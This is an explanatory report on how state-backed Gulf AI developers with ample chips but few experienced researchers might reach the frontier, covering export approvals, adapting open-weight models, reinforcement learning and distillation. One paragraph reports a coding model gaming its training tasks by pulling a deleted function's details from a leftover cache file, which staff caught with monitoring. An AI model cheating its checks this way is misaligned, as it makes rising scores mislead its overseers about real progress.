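# How AI developers with ample compute but few senior researchers approach the frontier

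## Developers with chips but few researchers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Training one takes a lot of processing power (compute), a huge body of text, and people who have done it before. A handful of companies, most of them American, have all three. Some other developers have the money and political standing to buy advanced chips by the tens of thousands, but employ few people who have ever led a frontier training run. The clearest examples are state-backed organisations in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Their obvious strategy is to be a fast follower, which reaches a capability soon after the leaders by reusing what the leaders have released, sold or taught.

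### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This stage produces most of the model's knowledge and accounts for most of the computing cost. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not reliably follow instructions, reason at length or refuse dangerous requests.

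Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good example answers. The rest is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing software, and a checker scores the outcome, for example by whether the tests now pass. Training then shifts the parameters towards behaviour that scored well.

If the developer then puts the parameters online, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it and train it further. Open weights reveal little about how the developer made them. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) made this distinction when the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi published six models along with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Some Chinese developers publish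 the weights but reveal little about the rest.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is attractive because the teacher's outputs cost very little compared with the research that made the teacher capable of producing them.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Such a model does not push every token through all of its parameters; a small routing component picks a few blocks, the "experts", and skips the others. The K2 Team at IFM (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, described a flagship with about 375 billion parameters that uses some 23 billion of them for any one token. The smaller number, the active parameters, sets the computing cost, and it goes into the usual estimate of what a training run takes:

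FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

FLOP here is a count of arithmetic operations. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 1 billion active parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real run, so one chip would need around 170 days for the job and a hundred chips would need under two days.

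The formula leaves out the extra compute needed for very long documents and for the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. It also omits failed runs and the small trial runs that come before the main one. These may use a lot of compute when a developer does not already know the training recipe.

### The frontier in December 2026, and the developers behind it

The strongest publicly released models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released; Anthropic and OpenAI each referred to tests of such models in a joint statement of 5 December. A developer that matches the best public model is therefore still behind the lab that built it.

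Four Gulf organisations matter most here. The computer scientist Eric Xing founded the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research centre, makes the Falcon models. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group backed by the sovereign fund Mubadala, builds data centres and sells cloud computing through its subsidiary Core42. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up Humain, the Saudi counterpart to G42, in May 2025.

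Saying that these four have few researchers is a judgement, since there is no public count of the people in the Gulf who have led a frontier training run. The description probably fits Humain best, because the company is so young, and IFM worst, because IFM has trained its own base models and published the whole process. The chips are also unevenly spread, and the organisations with the longest record of training models don't have the firmest claim on them.

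### Approved chips and running chips

Gulf developers buy American chips, so the U.S. government decides how many they can get. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they meet security and reporting requirements.

If one company received all 35,000 chips and used them for a single ninety-day run, at roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, the run would total about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than a hundred times the formula's estimate for pre-training IFM's flagship. With that many chips, a lack of hardware would not stop a Gulf developer from training a model of that class.

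The UAE's position improved again in July 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips can now go without a licence to UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and unless they have become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US firms, which analysts Hancock spoke to saw partly as a way to keep receiving chips. The rule does not list the research institutes MBZUAI and TII, and its approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees.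 It is not clear whether either institute counts as a government agency.

Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Saudi Arabia and Israel are outside the favoured group of countries. Humain's access to chips still depends on approvals like those granted in November 2025.

An approval only gives permission to buy chips, and data centres are announced long before they are running. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), presented a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. Seventeen months later, G42 still expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Iran struck Gulf states in March 2026, damaging two Amazon data centres in the UAE,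 and a month later named the campus's main cluster, Stargate UAE, as a target. The UAE is now redesigning the campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites, with unknown effects on cost and schedule, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Even once open, Stargate UAE would add little to Emirati model training, because G42 is building it for OpenAI and its partners to operate.

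Humain's plans show the same split between hosting and training, with better numbers. In October 2026 The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported new capacity of which 50 megawatts would go to an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gave the breakdown:

| Phase | Power | Chips | Intended user | Target date |
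|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell B300 | 14 MW | about 6,000 | not specified | from late 2026 |
| Vera Rubin | 50 MW | about 15,000 (pro rata) | unnamed US customer | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin | 20 MW | about 6,000 (pro rata) | Humain's own cloud | July or August 2027 |

Neither Vera Rubin project has a final agreement yet. Humain would therefore control at most about 12,000 of the 27,000 chips, and fewer would be left for training its own models because a cloud business rents chips out. The table's figures for the B300 phase work out to about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, all 35,000 approved chips would need roughly 80 megawatts, far less than the gigawatts in the press releases or Humain's own target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

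The capacity running today is smaller. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that a first installation of AMD chips at Humain was live and serving customers, with up to 250 megawatts more planned from 2027. Hancock cited official Saudi figures of 467 megawatts for the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, but that total covers every operator and every kind of computing. Of the four developers, only IFM has a recent, documented training cluster. The K2 Team trained its models on servers of eight H200s each, in an IFM fleet that also runs other workloads. The H200 is a generation older than the chips in the approvals.

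### What experienced researchers supply

A developer with enough chips can carry out any training run, including a bad one. Someone has to decide what to run, and they make most of those decisions before the expensive part of training begins.

No developer has enough compute to try ten data mixes (the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and so on) at full size. Developers can test each candidate on small models instead, but the best mix for a small model on a short run can be the wrong one for a large model on a long run. The K2 Team therefore chose its mix by predicting each candidate's scores at full scale, which led it to use more web text. Making such predictions, and knowing when to trust them, is a large part of a senior researcher's job.

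The same problem comes up with the settings of the training program. One of them is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. IFM's small runs suggested that the best learning rate falls with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs half the rate. This rule held up well enough to use. The results were less clear for batch size, the amount of text the model reads between adjustments. The team began with a target of 67 million tokens, close to the figure that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had published for its V3 model. It scaled the target down, tried it on three small models, and compared it with a batch half as large. On the training text, the smaller batch did better all three times, by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back for testing, the advantage shrank to about 1% or less in two cases and vanished in the third. The team still halved the batch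 for the 375-billion-parameter run. That may well have been the right choice, but a person had to make it because the experiments did not settle the question.

Training runs can also go wrong. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, can rise sharply without warning weeks into a run. The cause might be a bad stretch of data, a failing chip, a bug or an unlucky setting, and the remedies differ. IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps so that it could roll back, and it automated some of the restarts. Working out the cause is harder than restarting from a checkpoint, and if a team guesses wrong, the run may fail again at the same point a few days later.

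The least visible contribution of senior researchers is knowing what does not work. Papers mostly report successes, but someone who has spent years at a frontier lab remembers which plausible ideas failed there and will not spend a month of cluster time on them. One small failure that was published occurred when IFM applied its mathematics training to its smallest model. The model's outputs lost their variety, which left reinforcement learning with nothing to choose between, so the team had to alternate mathematics with coding. Other developers can now avoid that mistake, but the K2 Team itself remarked that the data and decisions behind open-weight models are rarely disclosed.

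A developer with spare chips can find some answers by running more experiments. Two hundred small trials will teach it more than ten, and it can survive a failed run that would ruin a developer with less compute. But someone still has to choose the trials and interpret them, and small trials can disagree, as the batch-size case shows. How much judgement a newcomer can take from others matters more, and it can apparently take quite a lot. For three of its models, IFM adopted the depth, width and attention layout of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the design of its expert blocks follows DeepSeek's.

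### The opposite case: Chinese labs

Alibaba and DeepSeek have the reverse problem of strong teams but restricted access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department has tightened its controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to keep Chinese companies short of the compute that frontier models need. Those companies still produce the best open-weight models in the world.

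Chinese labs have shown that skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Gulf developers have the opposite problem, and the Chinese labs' success doesn't show whether ample chips can make up for a lack of skill. Many of the methods these labs are admired for are also ways of getting more from limited hardware, which are less useful to a developer with hardware to spare.

Some of the evidence does apply to these developers. Chinese results suggest that training a model some months behind the frontier does not require the world's largest clusters, which is encouraging for a buyer with 35,000 chips on order. Followers in any country can also build on the released weights and technical reports.

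Trading Gulf chips directly for Chinese expertise would suit both sides, but it has just become harder. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. The rule does not stop Chinese researchers from taking jobs in Abu Dhabi.

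### The routes

A developer in this position can download an open-weight model and adapt it with further training, as HUMAIN (2025) announced it would do for its Arabic assistant with Nvidia's open Nemotron technologies. It can train a model on the outputs of stronger open-weight or closed models. It can pre-train a base model and have existing models write much of the training text, as IFM did with K2-Horizon. It can also address the shortage of researchers directly by hiring teams from abroad and, increasingly, by giving research work to AI agents.

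## Adapting an open-weight model

The cheapest way to start is to download an open-weight model and keep training it. The model's original developer has already made the riskiest decisions, such as choosing the data mix for a pre-training run lasting months, and the new developer inherits any mistakes.

IFM took this route in September 2025 with K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, reported what they did at each stage and what it gained. In March 2026 the American company Cursor did something similar on a far larger scale. It turned Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, into a coding agent called Composer 2. (Moonshot's K2 models and IFM's have nothing in common except the name.)

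### Choosing the base

The size of the base model determines how much hardware the project needs and how many trial runs the team can do. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H200 chip. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and, at one byte each, almost fills the memory of a server with eight H200s. Training takes several times more memory. Cheng and colleagues chose 32 billion partly because a small model allows fast iteration, which is very useful to a team that is still learning. A larger base model usually contains more knowledge, and a developer with thousands of chips has enough hardware to train one. Such a developer can also use both sizes, as Cursor did when it ran some experiments on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and built the product on Kimi.

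Many developers publish a model both as a raw base and in post-trained form. Cheng and colleagues picked a model that Alibaba had not tuned for reasoning, so that any improvement would be due to their own recipe. That reason suits a research project better than a product. A developer that plans only light changes should start from the post-trained version to keep its instruction-following and refusals. Continued pre-training on a lot of new text tends to erode both, so a developer planning that loses less by starting from the raw base.

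Benchmark tables are a poor guide to which base model will turn out best. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor compared DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 but ignored their scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes those scores so much. It instead tested more basic abilities, namely knowledge of programming libraries, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's own private code. DeepSeek did best on the last two, but Kimi scored 83.2% on the knowledge test against DeepSeek's 68.9% and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, so Cursor chose Kimi. The private code made a good test because no outside model could have trained on it. An Arabic project could use a newspaper or ministry archive that has never been online in the same way.

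Licences vary more than the term "open" suggests. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. The newsletter Memorandum reported that Zhipu, another Chinese lab, used the similarly permissive MIT licence for its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 adds the condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. After reports that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi, Moonshot said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

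Meta's Llama licences impose more conditions. A company that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs Meta's permission to use it, and since Llama 3 the name of any derived model must begin with "Llama". Most state developers will never reach 700 million users, but they must follow the naming rule from the start. For example, a Kazakh-language model from Abu Dhabi is called Llama-3.1-Sherkala.

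A base model's country of origin matters mostly for political reasons. Developers that choose an American model over a Chinese one, as Humain did with Nemotron, give up some capability for an easier relationship with the US government.

### Continuing the pre-training

The next step is more pre-training, on the kinds of text that were too scarce in the base model's training data. K2 Think skipped this stage. Cursor trained Kimi mostly on code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, in passages of 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects.

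Cursor also tested whether continued pre-training was worthwhile. It gave the small Qwen model three different amounts, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards afterwards.

The first problem in adapting a model to Arabic is its vocabulary. A model processes text as tokens from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 2 contains very little Arabic, so an Arabic word breaks into several pieces, often single letters, and takes several times as much compute to process as it should. When Inception, a G42 subsidiary, adapted Llama 2 for its Jais family of models in 2024, it added 32,000 Arabic tokens to the list. It first trained only the parameters that represent individual tokens, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained everything together. The largest version, with 70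 billion parameters, was trained on about 330 billion tokens of Arabic. By the usual formula, that took roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or four days on a thousand H200s, which a Gulf developer can easily afford.

A model trained heavily on one language can lose some of its ability in another. SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, also started several of its ALLaM models from Llama 2. It reported that training on a mixture of Arabic and English taught the model Arabic without damaging its English, and that translated texts helped knowledge carry over between the two languages.

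These projects added a language rather than approaching the frontier. By the time the adapted Jais models came out, Llama 2 was a year old and Meta had released Llama 3 and 3.1.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning examples

For supervised fine-tuning, the imitation part of post-training, IFM used a public dataset called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. It contains long step-by-step answers to problems in mathematics, code and science, along with some general chat. A different model wrote those answers, so K2 Think relied on distillation as well as on another developer's base model.

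This stage raised K2 Think's score to about 79.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-question American mathematics contest, with one attempt per question. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, or about half a pass through the data. Its coding score improved more slowly, reaching 56.4% on the LiveCodeBench test.

Fine-tuning of this kind is cheap and needs no system for running and scoring attempts, so it is the obvious stage for an inexperienced team to try first.

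### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

IFM then trained the model on nearly 92,000 problems from the Guru dataset. The problems cover mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and a program can check their answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem.

Cheng and colleagues credited this stage with an improvement of only about 5% on AIME 2024. The same recipe improved the original Qwen base model by nearly 40%, but that model still finished well below the fine-tuned one. They suspected that heavy fine-tuning leaves a model less able to explore other ways of solving a problem. To save compute, they also tried limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and raising the limit to 32,000 later, but this left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning began.

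Cursor relied on reinforcement learning much more. Its model practised on coding tasks in simulated sessions of the Cursor product, each in its own virtual machine, and a single cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The results look different depending on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's setup | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
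| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The model gained 25 points on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers and runs in the same environment Cursor used for training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the result Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor made the model much better as an agent within its own product, but it is less clear how much the model improved at programming in general. Its successor, Composer 2.5, also did well on outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* listed it as third on the index of coding agents from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

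Even when a model's answers can be checked automatically, people still need to watch for cheating. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company generated 25 times as many artificial tasks for that model as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Cursor's staff caught such tricks with monitoring tools, but a less experienced team might have mistaken the rising scores for progress. The Composer 2 report names 54 contributors, so the project was not small even though Cursor started from another developer's model.

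### Extra computation at answer time

A developer can also improve a finished model by spending more compute on each question. In K2 Think, an outside model first writes a short plan. K2 Think then produces three answers, and an outside model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. Cheng and colleagues measured each part separately, averaging over 16 runs:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD |
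|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 |
| With a plan only | 85.21 | 81.04 | 71.87 | 58.97 |
| With best of three only | 90.77 | 81.22 | 71.16 | 59.47 |
| With both | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 |

The full procedure added between 3.5 and 7.3 points. On AIME 2024, the entire gain came from choosing among three answers, and the plan alone slightly lowered the score. More than thirty system prompts made almost no difference.

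Three answers of about 20,000 tokens each use nearly three times the compute of the single 21,500-token answer the model wrote without the procedure. A developer with spare chips can supply the extra compute, though every question requires it. The procedure also makes the score harder to interpret because outside models did some of the work, and critics disputed K2 Think's results partly for this reason.

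### Whether the base sets the ceiling

If later training can only bring out what a base model already contains, then whoever makes the base decides how good the final product can be. The evidence for this comes mostly from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

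pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 hard problems. With one attempt at each it solves about two, and with 256 attempts at each it solves about 99. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The new model solves about 54 problems on the first attempt, a large improvement, but it can't solve more than 60, however many attempts it gets.

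*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models, including versions of the Qwen2.5-32B base that K2 Think used. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. They also found that the base model could have produced the trained model's lines of reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher added new ones.

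K2 Think's results are consistent with the finding about distillation. After fine-tuning on another model's solutions, it solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems within about 128 attempts per problem, while the Qwen base model stayed well below that.

The likely cause is that reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs (2026)* argues this and concludes that training needs some outside structure to get started on such problems. With a suitable curriculum, according to the paper, a model can go beyond what its base model can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* deals with problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these, ordinary training can settle on one way of answering too early, and the model loses solutions it used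 to find. The paper's remedy protects those solutions but does not create new ones.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives (2026)* gives the best reason to doubt that the base model sets a fixed ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. It argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already perform, and that these then combine into solutions the base model did not have. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A base model that gets each step right half the time will solve a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve it more than a third of the time. Success once in a million attempts is too rare to be useful, even if the ability was arguably in the base model all along.

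Cursor's results also count against the ceiling. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts kept rising. Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer training and tasks with many steps might give different results from the short mathematics runs they studied. How much Composer 2's results contradict theirs depends on the number of attempts, since their base models outscored the trained ones only when given many attempts.

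The base model limits where reinforcement learning can begin, but a developer can shift that limit by training the model on new text, a teacher model's solutions or a better sequence of problems. Before starting a large run, a team can have the base model make a few hundred attempts at the target problems. If the model never succeeds on some kind of problem, more reinforcement learning on the same problems is unlikely to help.

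### Inherited gaps and political slant

Training on contest mathematics does little for a model's general knowledge. K2 Think narrowly beat GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, across four mathematics tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, K2 Think scored 9.95% and GPT-OSS scored 18.58%. A smaller model has less room for facts, and the later training stages added few new ones.

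Political slant is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which questions will reveal it. Chinese rules require developers to control what their models say about politics, and some of that control can remain in the weights after a foreign developer retrains the model. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warned that widespread use of Chinese models can embed Communist Party ideology and security vulnerabilities in foreign systems. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, treats the spread of such models as an export of information control. Its case studies are Qwen, Kimi K2 and NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users.

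A Gulf developer may not care about every answer that worries officials in Stockholm or Washington, and its own government will have its own sensitive subjects. It still needs to know what slants its model has inherited. Starting from the base model avoids whatever the original developer added in post-training, but not the effects of the text it chose for pretraining. Western models have slants too, and an Arabic test set should also cover those. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards, including those the new developer wanted to keep.

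### Depending on the next release

Nobody can take back weights that a developer has downloaded, but an adapted model needs a newer base before long because the frontier keeps moving. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. By May 2026 it was training a much larger model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute. SpaceXAI then bought Cursor and in July released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Cursor had user data and a partner with a huge cluster, but a developer without its own pre-training team would have had to wait for Moonshot, which makes Kimi, to release a newer base.

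Meta no longer looks like a dependable supplier of open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, and Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but not all. In September 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. This split makes commercial sense, but it means outsiders may get a good base model rather than the best one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judged it uncertain whether Chinese developers' various ways of making money from open weights would last.

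Beijing could also restrict releases. In July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the next day President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) noted that Xi also warned about AI's advance in the same speech, and suggested that limits might now be necessary. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expected a tiered system. If China does limit exports, followers will first lose access to the most capable new models, which are the ones they need.

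### The House chairmen's report

American politics may make it harder to build on Chinese models, even if Chinese developers keep releasing them. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April, in which they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

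A report published on the House Homeland Security Committee's website (2026) found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. It compared the situation to the use of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. It also argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Some new Chinese licences, it noted, require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

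*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes twelve recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" listing an AI product's components. Under such rules, a model like K2 Think would probably still count as Chinese despite retraining or a new name. The recommendations are not law, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also said that the US could sanction foreign models found to be stealing American intellectual property, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*.

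Replacing a base model also takes time. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, told the committees it might need six months to replace just one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. A developer that has added its own vocabulary, continued the pre-training and run reinforcement learning would have to repeat most of that work on a new base, although it could reuse its data and test sets.

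A Gulf developer could lose American government contractors and infrastructure companies as customers because of the base model it chooses. It may also risk its supply of chips, which the US controls. Washington has little power to stop the developer from downloading a model, but it could make the choice of base model a condition of the next chip approval.

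## Training on the outputs of stronger models: methods and limits

Most of K2 Think's gain in mathematics came from training on solutions generated by another model. Training on a teacher model's text is a common form of distillation, but the teacher can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, score the student model's outputs, or set problems and grade the answers. Anyone who can query a model can collect its text, but the methods that use probabilities usually require the teacher's weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

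### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Ordinary pre-training compares the probabilities a model gives to every possible next token with the one token that actually came next. The classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, compares them with the teacher's probabilities instead:

loss = − Σ P(teacher) × ln P(student), summed over every token in the vocabulary

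Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with" and only three tokens can follow. Training moves each token's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push if the text continues with "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| food | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
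| milk | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

Ordinary training lowers the probability of "food" because the word in this particular text is "water". Training on the teacher's probabilities raises it, since "food" is also a good answer. The loss here is 1.12, and it can't fall below 0.90, the value it reaches when the student matches the teacher exactly. Many versions also flatten both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which gives the less likely tokens more influence.

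Most commercial services return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A developer with the teacher's weights can compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but the full set is hard to store. K2-Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At two bytes per probability, each position in the text takes half a megabyte, and a trillion positions take about 500 petabytes. Developers therefore keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or run the teacher alongside the student. The two models must also share a vocabulary so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

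Running the teacher adds the cost of its predictions to the usual estimate:

FLOP ≈ (6 × student parameters + 2 × teacher parameters) × tokens

An 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher needs about 112 billion operations per token, against 48 billion for ordinary training.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation is worth using instead of ordinary pre-training. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with the students learning only from the teachers' probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pre-training when text and compute are limited. With enough of both, ordinary pre-training catches up or wins, though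 larger students need more before it does. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and wants only one student from it, ordinary pre-training is always better.

Gulf developers can download a teacher model, so they meet the condition that one already exists. But this method mainly saves compute, which they have plenty of. The experiments also used models far smaller than frontier models and measured next-token prediction, so they provide little evidence about reasoning or long tasks.

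### Learning from written answers

A developer with access only to the teacher's text can send the teacher questions, collect the answers and fine-tune the student on them. The student still learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but it sees only samples drawn from them. Of ten answers about the tablets, roughly six would be "water", three "food" and one "milk". The student needs more examples to learn what the full list of probabilities would have shown it at once, but the teacher can be any model that answers questions, although its owner may not permit this use.

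Generating the teacher's answers often takes more compute than training the student on them. For a dataset of 400,000 problems, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* estimates 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generating the answers and 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training an 8-billion-parameter student. However, a developer can reuse the answers for many students, and many such datasets are free to download.

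Training on a stronger model's outputs had a poor reputation for a while. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported that student models could pick up a proprietary model's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Students then mostly imitated short chat answers. Later models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, showed their long reasoning in full, so students could copy the reasoning as well as the answer.

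In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open study of how to build such a dataset. In each of more than 1,000 experiments, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training on the best source of coding questions produced scores about 17 points higher than training on the worst, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. Using the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen. Asking the teacher for sixteen answers to each question did about as well as collecting more questions, so a developer can easily enlarge its dataset without finding new questions.

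The team then scaled the recipe to 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, 15 points above the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had made from R1. To score this well, OpenThinker3-7B must have learned more than its teacher's tone.

The 2023 warning still partly applies outside reasoning, as K2 Think's weak general knowledge suggests. Guha and colleagues also tested distilled models on reworded versions of simple puzzles. Scores varied widely even though the logic had not changed, and models with added reinforcement learning had the same weakness.

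### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that has studied only the teacher's solutions has rarely seen its own mistakes. After an early slip it is in a situation that never came up in training, and one error leads to another. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores every token:

score = ln P(teacher) − ln P(student)

Suppose the student makes a mistake on a question about a shirt that costs $80 before a 25% discount, and that each piece of its answer is a single token.

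| The student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 80 is | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| so the price is 80 − 25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
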